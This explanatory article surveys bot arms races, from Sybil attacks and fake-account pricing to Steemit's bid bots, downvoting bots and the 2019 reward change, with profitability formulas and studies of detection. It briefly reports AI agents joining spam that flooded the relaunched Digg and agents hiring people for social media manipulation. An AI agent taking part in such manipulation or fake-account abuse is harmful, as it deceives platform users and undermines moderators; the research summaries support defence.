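# Bot Arms Races on Social and Reputation Platforms and What They Show About AI Agent Ecosystems

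## Bots, fake accounts and how to judge a defence

In a bot arms race, some people run programs to abuse an online platform, others run programs to stop them, and each side keeps adapting to the other. Such contests have gone on for more than two decades over email inboxes, Wikipedia articles, Reddit forums and votes that carried money on the blockchain site Steemit. In 2026 they also involve AI agents, some on networks built for agents. The older contests left long records that are relevant to the newer problem of overseeing large numbers of AI agents that interact with one another.

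### The terms

A bot is a program that acts through an account on a platform, for instance by posting, voting, editing or removing content. A program that replies to every mention of a film with its cast list is a bot. A defensive bot detects, removes or penalises abuse. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) uses "bot" more broadly, for any program that runs continuously, makes decisions without human intervention and responds to its surroundings. This includes the crawlers that collect web pages for search engines. The paper also sorts bots into benevolent and malevolent ones, which takes some judgement. It classes high-frequency trading programs as malevolent because they make markets more volatile, which many traders would dispute.

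An AI agent is a program built on a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. An AI agent told to promote a podcast might look for suitable forums, write a different post for each, read the replies and change its pitch. If it does this through an account, it is also a bot. An older kind of bot follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, so it is usually much easier to predict.

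The operator is the person or organisation that runs a bot or AI agent and can be held responsible for it. A shop that uses a program to answer customers' messages is the program's operator, even if another company wrote it. Reid and colleagues use a similar term, "principal", for the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts.

A reputation score is a number, computed from votes or ratings, that others use to decide whom or what to trust. An online seller's average star rating is one example.

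In a Sybil attack, one party uses many accounts to pose as many separate users, like a restaurant owner who opens fifty accounts and leaves fifty glowing reviews. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analysed the problem for peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers share work and no one is in charge. Such a network often gives the same job to several computers so that one dishonest machine cannot spoil the result, but this precaution fails if one machine is posing as all of them.

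Douceur argues that without a central authority, a network's only direct evidence that two identities belong to different parties is that they complete a task one party could not do alone. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as ten participants. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each test and create an unlimited number of identities. Letting existing members vouch for new ones does not help much, since enough fake members can vouch for any number of further fakes.

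### Why open platforms attract abuse

Unlike Douceur's networks, a social platform has an owner, who could in principle ask every newcomer for a passport. Most ask only for a code sent by text message, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science* of the market that sells such codes. Vendors run banks of real and virtual SIM cards and sell the verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices over a year of $0.10 for an account on X or Instagram, $0.11 on TikTok and $1.02 on WhatsApp. Prices also varied by country, averaging $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID.

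Votes, followers and rank are worth money. Influencers buy fake followers to look popular, which *Economics of Social Media Fake Accounts* (Huang and Liu, 2025) models as a game between influencers, consumers, advertisers and the platform. Whole accounts are also sold. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 social media accounts for sale on the marketplace Fameswap, at a combined asking price of $366.7 million. Asking prices overstate the size of the market, though. The 1,590 transactions that disclosed an amount totalled $1.16 million, or about $730 each.

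This trade can reach a platform before it has many users. TechSpot (2026) reported that Digg, a once-popular link-sharing site, reopened on 14 January 2026 and shut again on 14 March. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said in a statement quoted by Slashdot that spammers had noticed Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so a post there could raise a site in search results. AI agents and other automated accounts arrived within hours. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts but still could not tell which votes were real. Mezzell was explaining his own company's failure, and Digg also struggled to draw people away from established sites such as Reddit, so bots are probably only part of the reason it closed.

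### When abuse pays

Suppose a fake account costs c to set up and earns v if it survives long enough to do its work, and suppose the platform removes it before then with probability q. On average the account earns (1 − q)v. Abuse therefore pays while

(1 − q)v > c

Suppose each account costs c = $0.10 to open and earns v = $1 if the platform doesn't stop it in time. An operator who opens 1,000 accounts spends $100. If the platform stops 80% of them in time, the remaining 200 earn $200 and the operator doubles the money. If it stops 95%, the remaining 50 earn $50 and the operator loses half. The platform must stop more than 90% of accounts for the operator to lose money. At c = $0.50, it needs to stop only a little more than 50%.

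The $1 figure is a convenient round number with a little evidence behind it. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), which studied a marketplace where AI agents pay people for tasks, found a median price of $1 per worker for social media manipulation. That median is based on five listings and is for human workers, not bots.

This reasoning predates the current market. *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* (Margolin and Levine, 2008) proposed that each system has a critical value, and that an attack is worthwhile only when the ratio of the attacker's prize to the cost of an identity exceeds it. In the notation above, the ratio is v/c and the critical value is 1/(1 − q). The critical value is 10 for a defence that stops 90% of accounts and 100 for one that stops 99%.

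Real values of c and q are available for seven platforms. In autumn 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers for posts they had created (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). They identified 30,011 accounts that delivered this engagement and checked five weeks later which still existed. They also collected market prices for fake accounts. Dividing the price of an account by the share that survived gives the amount each surviving account must earn for the operator to break even.

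| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Removed within five weeks | Break-even earnings per surviving account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1 cent |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7 cents |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 8 cents |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14 cents |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 15 cents |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 26 cents |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | about €18 |

X removed twenty times the share of accounts that TikTok did, but the break-even figures are almost the same because an account on X cost less than a fifth as much. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 estimate that ten euros buys about 200 fake comments, or 5 cents each. At that price, two comments from a surviving account cover the cost on either platform.

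These figures overstate how well the platforms defend themselves. The q in the condition is the chance of removal *before* the account pays off, and on average about 76.5% of the fake engagement arrived within 72 hours of purchase. Many of the accounts that disappeared over five weeks had probably already delivered their engagement. VKontakte, a Russian social network, is the extreme case. It deleted 96% of the accounts, but 70% of the fake engagement was still there after four weeks. If q is instead the share of engagement removed, about 30%, the break-even figure for VKontakte falls from €18 to roughly €1.

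A platform that estimates c, the cost of an account, from the price of a phone number will tend to set it too high, because one number can verify several accounts. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) show that if a number costs K and serves m accounts, each account's share is only K/m. Using published phone-verification prices, they found that per-account estimates overstated the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. A platform that believes c is $0.50 when v is $1 thinks it has to stop half of all fake accounts. If its estimate is 4.3 times too high, the true c is about $0.12 and it has to stop 88%. Market prices for finished accounts, like those in the table, are a safer guide because they should already reflect the sharing.

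The condition also treats v as fixed, whereas an extra account often earns less than the one before. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives an example in which a reward of 10 goes to participants in proportion to the number of identities each presents. Each identity costs 0.1, and a player faces others who present 3 in total. With one identity, the player expects to gain 10 × 1/4 − 0.1 = 2.4. With two, the player expects 10 × 2/5 − 0.2 = 3.8. Extending the calculation gives a peak gain of about 6.8 at 14 identities, after which each new one costs more than it brings in.

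When identities are free, the best strategy is to make as many as possible. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), which studies communities whose members pay each other in tokens, finds the same and adds that a modest cost will often be enough to stop people from doing this. The cost needed depends on the reward. In the example with the reward of 10, the cost of an identity would have to rise from 0.1 to 1.5 before a second one stopped being worthwhile.

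### Four tests of a defence

A defence can make abuse unprofitable and still leave a platform worse off. Four tests, used together, give a fair idea of whether a defence has stabilised the platform.

The first test of a defence is how much abuse still reaches people, and whether that amount stays down once attackers have had time to adapt. The number of accounts banned is a poor substitute. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and closed anyway, and a rising count can mean either better detection or more spam.

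A defence can also harm honest users through false positives, which are legitimate content or accounts that it treats as abuse. When most users are honest, even a low error rate produces many false positives. On a site with 100,000 honest accounts and 1,000 fake ones, a filter that removes 95% of the fake accounts and 1% of the honest ones would remove 950 fake accounts and 1,000 honest ones.

Raising c also harms honest users in ways that are harder to see. *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) starts from the fact that anyone with a bad reputation online can return under a new name. Communities can still cooperate, but only if newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with poor treatment until they have a record. An entry fee lets members trust newcomers sooner, but it shuts out people who would have gained little from joining. More expensive verification can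 also burden honest people more than attackers, because an honest person pays the whole increase for one account while an attacker spreads it over several. Maleki and colleagues favour a cap on the number of accounts per phone number. If the cap is low enough, it removes the attacker's saving without changing the price of a single account.

The third test is how much work a defence leaves for people. Somebody still has to write the rules, hear appeals and deal with whatever the software misses. A bot that deletes spam but generates many complaints has mostly shifted the work to the people who handle them. Users do some of this work unpaid, and it can achieve little. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the surviving fake accounts to the platforms, no platform removed more than a quarter of them, and X removed 2.5%. AI agents make the test harder to pass because they can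 act faster than people can review their actions.

The last question is what happens when the defence fails or its owner leaves. A volunteer who runs a defensive bot may lose interest or stop paying for the server. Douceur warned that a system which relies on identity checks made elsewhere can lose its protection through an apparently unrelated change. A platform that relies on phone numbers, for example, depends on how phone companies hand them out. A deliberate change to a single setting can also weaken a defence. In 2023 the anonymity network Tor raised the number of servers it allows per internet address from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues calculate that this cut the cost of one kind of attack by between 8% and 72%, depending on how the price of an address compares with the price of running a server.

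The tests conflict. A site that closed registration altogether would do very well on the first and very badly on the second.

### Bots as populations

Much of the research on platforms looks at whole populations of bots rather than applying these tests to one bot at a time. Tsvetkova and colleagues give the basic reason, which is that bots interact even when nobody designed them to. Suppose one bot changes American spellings to British and another does the reverse. Each passes any test of its own accuracy, but on the same page they will keep reversing each other's changes until somebody notices. Inspecting either program alone would miss the fault, because it arises from how the two interact.

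Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, borrow their methods from ecology. They group bots into "species" by behaviour, then follow how each species grows, shrinks or adapts when the platform changes. This lets them study properties that no single bot has, such as the variety of the population or its dependence on one dominant member. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents, that a system of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe.

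The profitability condition has the same dependence, since none of its three quantities depends on one account alone. In the shared-reward example, a second identity's earnings depend on how many identities everyone else presents. The price of an account changes with demand, and the University of Cambridge found that prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the month before national elections. The removal rate q stays the same only until attackers find out what the defence detects.

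## How vote buying worked on Steemit

Steemit is a blogging site where votes decide how much money each post earns. It runs on Steem, a blockchain (a public record of transactions shared by many computers) that started in March 2016 and made its first payouts that July. By the end of August 2018, the site had paid its users more than $40 million. It also had a busy market in votes, in which bots sold votes to authors and large token holders rented their voting power to the bots.

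### From a vote to a payout

The main token is STEEM, a cryptocurrency that people can trade on exchanges. To influence rewards, a user must lock STEEM up as Steem Power. Locking is instant, but in 2017 and 2018 unlocking took thirteen weeks, in equal weekly instalments. Steem (2017), the project's white paper, defends the delay as a way to keep control with people who take a long-term view.

Steemit's reward rules had little official documentation, so researchers worked them out from the source code. *Financial Incentives in Crowdsourced Content Curation* (Monteoliva Mosteiro, 2018) found that the software created new STEEM at about 9% a year and put three quarters of it into a shared reward pool. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) puts the pool's intake in August 2018 at about 53,800 STEEM a day, or roughly $135,000 at the paper's exchange rate.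 Readers pay nothing themselves, but the pool does not grow when people vote more, so a vote that raises one post's payout lowers the payouts of others.

Leaving out a tiny constant, the number of "reward shares" that a vote adds to a post is

r = S × p × w / 50

Here S is the voter's Steem Power (their stake), p is their voting power (0 to 100%), and w is the strength they choose for that vote. A full-strength vote by someone with 10,000 Steem Power adds 200 reward shares. Votes count towards a post's payout for seven days, after which the post receives a part of the pool in proportion to its reward shares.

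Each full vote uses about 2% of the voter's voting power, which recovers by 20 percentage points a day. An account can therefore cast ten full votes a day, or one every 2 hours and 24 minutes, without weakening its later votes. If a program cast 100 full votes within five minutes, the last would carry less than a seventh of the weight of the first.

Until a rule change in August 2019, the author received 75% of a post's payout and the voters shared 25%. The voters' part favoured those who arrived early. If a post already had b reward shares, and ended the week with T, a vote that added r earned this fraction of the voters' money:

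(√(b + r) − √b) / √T

When a post received four equal votes, the first voter got 50% of the voters' reward, the second 21%, the third 16% and the fourth 13%. To stop bots from voting first before anyone had read the post, the software reduced the reward for votes in the first 30 minutes and gave the difference to the author. A vote cast after one minute kept a thirtieth of its reward.

Li and Palanisamy plotted when voting weight arrived and found two peaks. One came six seconds after a post appeared, and the other came at 1,803 seconds, in the first block of transactions after the 30-minute penalty ended. Six seconds is too short to read a blog post, so programs probably caused the early peak. The later peak shows that some voters, human or automated, timed their votes to suit the formula.

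### Why votes were for sale

The white paper's case for weighting votes by stake begins with Sybil attacks, which can distort the rankings on any site that gives each user one vote. Steem used "one-STEEM, one-vote" instead. A user who splits 10,000 Steem Power across 100 accounts gets 100 votes that add 2 reward shares each, for the same 200 that a single account would add. Under the profitability condition, the extra accounts have a cost but earn nothing. *A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2019) says that this kind of weighting can make Sybil attacks impossible. This is true of the total weight of a person's votes, but extra accounts still help them hide what they are voting for.

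The simplest abuse that remains needs no buyer. A holder can publish anything at all and vote for it. Monteoliva Mosteiro calculates that someone who did this ten times a day, at the reward rates of July 2018, would have increased their Steem Power by 19% in a year. (The thesis's own formula and inputs give 26%. The lower figure is what comes out if one counts only the author's 75% of each payout.)

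Selling votes takes little more effort. A buyer can estimate a vote's dollar value from public data and, because the ballot isn't secret, check afterwards that the seller cast it. Delegation lets holders lend their tokens' voting power while keeping the tokens. If Alice has 100 units of stake, lends 50 to Bob and borrows 30 from Carol, she votes with 80. Voting power stops regenerating at 100%, so holders lose potential income every day they leave it unused. This gives them a steady incentive to use their votes somehow, even if they have no time to read posts.

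According to the white paper, holders with locked-up tokens will vote in whatever way maximises the tokens' long-term value. This incentive would work well for a sole owner, but it is weak for one holder among thousands, who bears only a small share of any fall in the tokens' total value. If selling a vote brings in $70 more than casting it honestly, as in the example below, someone with 1% of all tokens profits from selling unless each sold vote lowers that total by more than $7,000.

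An earlier version of the rules may have made votes harder to sell. It calculated payouts from the square of a post's reward shares, so a vote was worth far more on a post that other people had already voted for. Ten shares on an ignored post gave it a score of 100, while the same 10 on a post that already had 90 raised its score from 8,100 to 10,000. In 2017 Steem made payouts simply proportional to shares, and a vote became worth the same on any post. One user's comment that year, *RE: A Radically Updated Steem Whitepaper*, blamed the switch for a surge in abuse but gave no measurements. Squaring also had a serious drawback, since it gave the largest voters even more than their proportional influence.

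### One round of a bid bot

A bid bot accepts payments from any number of users while its voting power regenerates, then divides one full vote among them in proportion to what they paid. Monteoliva Mosteiro describes this as by far the most common type of bot on Steemit and says authors could compare sellers on dedicated sites. The following round is a simplified example with invented dollar figures.

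1. Several holders delegate enough Steem Power to the bot for one full vote to add $100 to payouts.
2. Over the next two hours or so, authors send the bot $70 in total. Each payment carries a link to the post that the author wants to promote.
3. The bot votes. An author who paid $7 gets a tenth of the vote, which adds $10 to the payout of that post.
4. The payouts arrive when each post is a week old. The author who paid $7 keeps 75% of $10, or $7.50. Together the bidders receive $75 for their $70, a gain of about 7%.
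5. The bot has the $70, plus up to $25 in voter rewards. Its operator takes a cut and pays the rest to the delegators.

The bot collects the whole $25 if it waits out the 30-minute penalty and nobody else votes on those posts. If the operator keeps 10% of the $95, a delegator who supplied 40% of the stake gets $34.20. The delegator would have earned $10 by voting honestly with the same stake.

| What a holder does with a $100 vote | Holder's income | Other authors' gain |
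| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes for someone else's post | $25 | $75 |
| Sells it through a bid bot | $95, less the operator's cut | $5 |
| Votes for their own post | $100 | $0 |

Selling votes earns almost as much as self-voting and doesn't require the holder to write anything. In all three cases the $100 comes out of the payouts of other posts. A bid bot directs that money to whoever paid, rather than to a post that an honest voter thought was good.

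Casting a $100 vote would have taken about 0.75% of all Steem Power, given the reward pool's size in August 2018 and assuming all Steem Power was in full use. Few users could have had that much on their own, which helps explain why bots borrowed stake from several holders.

Bidders could easily lose money, because nobody knew the final total until the round closed. If another author had sent $10 at the last moment, raising total bids to $80, the author who paid $7 would have received $6.56, a loss of 6%. Some authors may have accepted a loss as the price of advertising, since the weight of a post's votes also decided whether it reached the front page.

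### The size of the market

Steem's openness made this trade unusually easy to study. Li and Palanisamy collected 539 million operations by 1.12 million users, covering March 2016 to August 2018. They looked for payments whose memo contained only a link to a recent post by the sender, and checked whether the recipient then voted for that post within seven days of its publication.

Of 18.2 million transfers, 5.0 million (27.7%) had such a memo, and 2.9 million (16.2%) also led to the vote. The account with the most sales made 113,068 and earned nearly $1 million, or just under $9 a vote. That is about 127 sales a day if it sold votes for the whole period, and more if it started later. An account can cast only ten full votes a day, so this one probably divided each among a dozen or more buyers.

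The 16% is a share of the number of payments. It doesn't directly measure the share of the reward pool that went to buyers, which could be larger or smaller. The test also detects vote selling rather than automation, so a person who sold votes by hand would count as a suspected bot, although 113,068 sales would be hard to make manually. The test surely misses some sales, such as those where the buyer added a note or paid in another currency. Another 2.1 million transfers had the right kind of memo but no vote followed. Some of these may have been bids that arrived too late or that the bot rejected.

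Monteoliva Mosteiro found that eight of the ten accounts that earned the most voter rewards in July 2018 were voting bots.

Li and Palanisamy also traced where the bots got their stake by mapping who had delegated to the 30 highest-earning suspected bots and whom those bots had paid. Most of the bots paid regular "rent" to several suppliers. The largest supplier earned more than $1.5 million this way, more than the top-selling bot took in from its customers.

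According to the paper, this supplier was also behind the top-ranked "witness", one of the 21 accounts that run the blockchain. Token holders elect 20 of the witnesses in votes weighted by stake. So at least one of the most influential people on the platform was also making a great deal of money from vote selling.

The sellers were easy to identify because they advertised, and many had names containing words like "boost" or "upvote". But Steem had no central owner who could close their accounts or delete the posts they promoted, so the chance of removal in the profitability condition was close to zero. Li and Palanisamy expected that if anyone started to act on payment records, bots could switch to Bitcoin or to a currency that hides its transactions.

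### When stake-weighted voting finds the best posts

Vote selling is a serious loss only if honest voting would have ranked posts better. Kiayias and colleagues tested this with a mathematical model of Steemit in which nobody buys or sells votes. Each voter likes each post to some degree between 0 and 1, and a post's true quality is the sum of these numbers over all voters. Voters take turns. On each turn, a voter looks at the top few posts in the current ranking and votes for their favorite among those they have not yet voted for, with a strength equal to how much they like it. The system succeeds if the final ranking matches the order of true quality.

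They prove that with Steemit's actual settings, success is certain only if every voter has the same stake and there are at most 70 posts. The limit of 70 comes from the time voting power takes to regenerate, which is 2,895 turns after a full vote. A turn lasts three seconds, so the week in which a post can earn rewards has 201,600 turns, and 201,599 remain after the first vote. Voting on 70 posts at full strength requires 69 × 2,895 = 199,755 further turns, while 71 posts would require 202,650. With more than 70 posts, voters have to cast some votes at reduced strength, and a worse post can rank first.

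Unequal stakes can distort the ranking even with very few posts. Suppose Ann has twice Ben's stake. Ann likes post X completely and Ben does not like it at all, so its true quality is 1 + 0 = 1. Ann likes post Y at 0.25 and Ben likes it completely, so its true quality is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Weighted by stake, X scores 2 × 1 = 2 and Y scores 2 × 0.25 + 1 = 1.5, so X ranks above Y despite its lower quality.

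This last result depends heavily on the paper's definition of quality, which counts everyone's opinion equally. A system that deliberately counts some opinions more than others was always likely to fail by that definition. Steem's designers wanted larger holders to have more say and could reject the definition. The limit of 70 posts is harder to dismiss because it applies even when all stakes are equal. However, this is a worst-case result. Some set of more than 70 posts will defeat the system, but the result doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary posts.

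Simulations with random preferences suggest that posts can easily end up in the wrong order even when voters are honest. With 270 honest voters and 70 posts, the final order was perfect, but with 300 voters and 100 posts, only the top three posts were in the right order.

Another set of simulations comes closer to vote buying. Kiayias and colleagues took 100 honest voters and added a group who voted only for one post, which nobody liked and which started at the bottom of the list. A small group barely helped the post, but with around 50 members it jumped to the top. Every voter had equal stake, so a group of 50 held a third of the total.

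Even one selfish voter disrupted the exact order of the top posts, but that measure is very strict, since a single misplaced post near the top fails it. The threshold of one third of the stake is more informative. A bid bot could borrow that much stake instead of owning it. On the real site, though, bots split their votes among many competing buyers, whereas the simulated group backed one post.

### Bots that wrote the posts

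Other bots on Steemit wrote posts and replies to collect author rewards. Kim, Shin and colleagues built a detector for these bots in *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques* (2021). They argue that users' downvotes, which reduce a post's payout, had made crude spam unprofitable, so the surviving bots wrote more like people, though they do not measure this change.

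Two of the researchers labelled 984 accounts by hand, using data from February to December 2019, and classed 325 as bots. Their main rule was that an account was a bot if it wrote ten or more times in a row from a fixed template, changing only details such as names, numbers and links. One of their examples is a message saying that a post has received a certain percentage upvote from a named account, so some of these "posting bots" may have been vote sellers notifying their customers.

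The detector looks for the same kind of repetition. It lists the words an account uses often, measures how far each of the account's posts is from that list, groups posts with similar distances, and examines the group closest to the list. Posts that a bot writes from a template have almost identical distances, while a person's posts vary more. The researchers combined these measurements with others from earlier work on Facebook and Twitter, such as how varied an account's vocabulary is and how many accounts it follows.

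The best combination classified 93% of accounts correctly. It caught 92% of the bots, and 86% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Adding data on cryptocurrency payments, which only a blockchain site could supply, improved some versions of the detector slightly and made others worse.

These scores probably overstate the detector's accuracy. Both the labels and the detector rely largely on repeated text, although the researchers say they also used other evidence, such as copied news articles. Bots also made up one third of the sample. The published scores imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 7% of the human accounts. On a site where 5% of accounts were bots, it would flag about 46 bots and 67 people in every 1,000 accounts. That is too many false positives for automatic penalties, but the detector could help choose which accounts a person should check.

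### Whether bots drove people away

*Impact of Bot Involvement in an Incentivized Blockchain-Based Online Social Media Platform* (Delkhosh, Gopal and colleagues, 2023) measured how human users responded to bots and found that more engagement by bots was associated with more engagement by people. The association weakened as a post gathered more votes. Kim and colleagues say that posting bots discourage real users from creating good content, and Li and Palanisamy warn that paid votes could fill the front page with spam. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither paper measured how human users responded.

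The study used a panel vector autoregression, a statistical model that follows many cases over time and predicts each quantity from the earlier values of all of them. This model can show that human activity tends to rise after bot activity, which is better evidence of an effect than a simple correlation. One plausible explanation is that a bot's vote lifts an obscure post to where people can see it but matters much less to a post that is already popular. This would also explain why the link weakens.

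However, a common cause is hard to rule out with this model. An author who pays for votes may also be promoting the post elsewhere. A higher STEEM price could also matter, since it makes every vote worth more to both bots and humans. Li and Palanisamy found that the number of new users each month closely followed the price. Delkhosh and colleagues found that changes in financial rewards shifted the behaviour of both humans and bots.

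The result is still evidence against the view that bots did only harm, because it would be hard to explain if bots were steadily driving people away. But it does not show that paid votes were good for Steemit. In the stylised round, $100 of the pool goes to the highest bidders regardless of how many people read and comment on their posts. Some of the extra human votes may also have gone to posts that were visible only because someone had paid.

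More recent evidence from the Chinese platform Weibo suggests that the benefit may be narrow. CommentRobot, a bot built on a language model, writes comments under users' posts there. According to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), a comment from the bot made other people more likely to engage with a post, but the bot did not get users to post more. Comments are different from paid votes, so the comparison is loose. If Steemit's bots had a similar effect, they increased engagement with existing posts without encouraging users to write new ones.

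## Downvoting bots and Steemit's rule change of August 2019

Steemit users who objected to bought votes could downvote a post, but they could not delete it or close an account. A downvote took money from a post, just as an upvote added it. Until August 2019, downvoting also cost the voter money, so few people had a financial reason to do it.

### What a downvote did and what it cost

A downvote is a vote with negative strength. A full-strength downvote from someone with 10,000 Steem Power removes the 200 reward shares that their upvote would have added. If a bid bot adds $100 to a post, a holder with as much stake as the bot can cancel all of it with one downvote. The $100 stays in the reward pool and slightly raises the payouts of all other posts.

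A downvote can also lower the author's reputation score, but only if the downvoter's score is higher. Monteoliva Mosteiro notes that Steemit's website hid posts by authors with negative scores, but the text could still be read on the blockchain.

A downvote earned the voter nothing and used as much voting power as an upvote. In the running example, a holder who used a $100 vote to cancel a bid bot's vote gave up the $25 they could have earned by voting honestly, or up to $95 from selling the vote. They would also have recovered only about 75 cents of the $100, even by voting only for their own posts, because they had about 0.75% of all active stake.

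In *EIP FAQ* (2019), trafalgar, a large holder who admitted to self-voting, estimated that someone would have to spend $200 a day to cancel trafalgar's rewards. At least 75% of the money saved would go to others who also sold votes or voted for themselves. Trafalgar concluded that fighting abuse was not worth the cost and that most large holders had given up.

### Cheetah and SteemCleaners

Some users fought abuse anyway. Holders could delegate stake to anti-abuse accounts as well as to bid bots, though they expected no payment from the anti-abuse accounts. The best known was SteemCleaners, a team that investigated plagiarism, spam and stolen identities and downvoted the accounts responsible.

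Cheetah was a bot that looked for copied text by searching the web for passages that matched new posts. When it found a close match, it left a comment linking to the other page. A match didn't prove theft, since plenty of bloggers reposted their own work, but the link made it easy for a person to check. Repeat offenders could end up on a blacklist and lose their payouts to downvotes. It was sensible to have the bot search and people judge, because searching the web is tedious for people and a program cannot easily tell whether an author had permission.

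Monteoliva Mosteiro criticized moderation bots in general because they relied on people acting against their own financial interests, and because their code could be secret, contain mistakes or reflect the owner's preferences. The thesis instead proposed a prediction market in which people would stake money on moderation decisions, and included a working prototype on another blockchain, Ethereum.

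People could also use downvotes to bully others. A large holder could wipe out a smaller user's payouts for any reason, and someone without much stake could pay a bot to do it. Monteoliva Mosteiro compares the resulting "downvoting wars" to Wikipedia's edit wars, in which users repeatedly undo each other's changes.

### How many downvoters were bots

*Exploring Downvoting in Blockchain-based Online Social Media Platforms* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined downvotes on Steemit from April 2016 to March 2020. About 46% of downvoters cast a single downvote, and 83% cast no more than ten. Only 3.55% cast more than 100, and the paper calls these "active downvoters". It classes about 14% of them as suspected bots, compared with 2.6% of all downvoters.

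These figures depend on a very simple test of account names. While checking the active downvoters by hand, the researchers noticed many similar names combining a word and a number, such as "cheetah01". They then treated every account with such a name as a suspected bot, and accounts that shared the same word as a group under one owner.

The test would count a person called "maria87" as a bot and miss "steemcleaners", whose name has no number. The paper gives no error rate, so the true share could be well above or below 14%. The voting records provide some supporting evidence, since members of some groups followed a single leader and downvoted the same posts. A test based on that behaviour would have been stronger. Li and Palanisamy used behaviour to detect vote selling by looking for payments followed by votes, and a bot could not have escaped their test by changing its name.

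A bot's name also doesn't show its purpose. Sun and colleagues suggest that Steemit could ban bots from voting, but their example of a suspicious name appears to come from the Cheetah family of defensive bots. A ban would have stopped some defensive bots from voting along with the abusive ones.

The paper also found that about 9% of downvotes were between pairs of users who had downvoted each other, a possible sign of retaliation. This figure is probably too high as an estimate of retaliatory votes. If Ann downvotes Ben once and Ben responds once, both votes count towards the 9%, but only Ben's is retaliation. However, the figure also leaves out retaliation from second accounts, and it doesn't measure how many people never downvoted because they feared a response.

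### The three changes

Steem's rules change through "hard forks", software updates that at least 17 of the top 20 witnesses must accept and that every computer on the network has to adopt at the same time. Hard fork 21 took effect on 27 August 2019. It included the Economic Improvement Proposal, a package meant to make self-voting and vote selling less profitable than choosing good posts. Steemit, the company behind the site, supported the package in *Improving the Economics of Steem* (2019).

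**A new reward curve.** Since 2017, a post's payout had been proportional to its reward shares. Vandeberg, in *Reward Curve Deep Dive*, explains why this worried Steemit, where vandeberg was a senior developer. Abusers lost nothing by spreading their votes over many small accounts and posts, where other users were unlikely to notice them. The new rule first converted a post's reward shares, R, into

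((R + s)² − s²) / (R + 4s)

and then paid the post in proportion to the result. The constant s is 2 trillion. That sounds enormous, but the software counts in tiny units, and a full vote by someone with 10,000 Steem Power added about 400 billion of them in 2019.

The formula is the same as R × (R + 2s) / (R + 4s), so the fraction is the portion of its reward shares that a post keeps. A post keeps 52% with one such vote, 75% with 20, and 95% with 200. Because small posts lose shares, each remaining share is worth more, which benefits large posts. In *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?* (2019), Steemit expected posts that would have earned less than 20 STEEM to earn less, and the rest to earn more.

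In *Complete guide to understand rewards in HF21* (2019), Jga compares the effect to a taxi's base fare, which a passenger pays again for every trip. Each well-rewarded post lost about 5.7 STEEM to the curve, however large its reward. A self-voter with enough stake to reward 60 such posts a day could gain 285 STEEM a day by concentrating those votes on 10. But those 10 posts would have much larger payouts and be easier for other users to find.

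**An even split.** Voters' share of each payout rose from 25% to 50%, and the author's fell from 75% to 50%.

The rule change gave each account a separate pool for downvotes, worth a quarter of its normal voting capacity. This was enough for one free full-strength downvote every 9.6 hours, or two and a half a day, compared with ten upvotes a day. The pool limited the number of free downvotes, not their strength. Smartsteem, a company that sold votes, seems to have misunderstood this when it told customers in *The Future* (2019) that someone whose upvote added $10 could remove only $2.50 with a free downvote. By jga's account, that person could remove the full $10.

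### When selling a vote stops paying

Suppose downvoters wipe out the payout from a bought vote with probability p, and bidders compete until they only break even. Under the old split, authors who buy a $100 vote receive 75(1 − p) on average, so that is the most they will pay. The bot also receives voter rewards of 25(1 − p). Selling the vote therefore earns

75(1 − p) + 25(1 − p) = 100(1 − p)

Under the new split, the two parts are 50(1 − p) each and the total is the same. What changes is the income from voting honestly, which rises from $25 to $50. Selling stops paying when

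- 100(1 − p) = 25, or p = 0.75, under the old split
- 100(1 − p) = 50, or p = 0.50, under the new one.

If downvoters catch 60% of bought votes, selling earns $40, which is much more than an honest vote earned before the change but less than it earned afterwards. If the operator keeps 10% of the income, selling becomes less attractive to the people who supply the stake, and the two thresholds fall to about 0.72 and 0.44. The thresholds rise if authors pay extra for the publicity.

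The downvote pool made it cheaper to reach the threshold. Under the new split, someone who sells ten $100 votes a day loses the incentive to do so once other users cancel five of them. Two holders, each with as much stake as the seller, can do this with their free downvotes, which matches trafalgar's prediction that dealing with each abuser would take two honest holders. Under the old rules, they would have had to cancel seven and a half votes a day and give up $187.50 in voter rewards.

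Two honest holders for every abuser is still a high requirement. If vote sellers and self-voters controlled a third of the active stake, everyone else would have to use all their free downvotes against them. If they controlled more, there would not be enough free downvotes to reach the threshold for all of them at once. Trafalgar cited estimates that honest voters made up less than 25% of active stake. At 25%, honest voters could cancel only about 8% of the other side's votes with their free downvotes.

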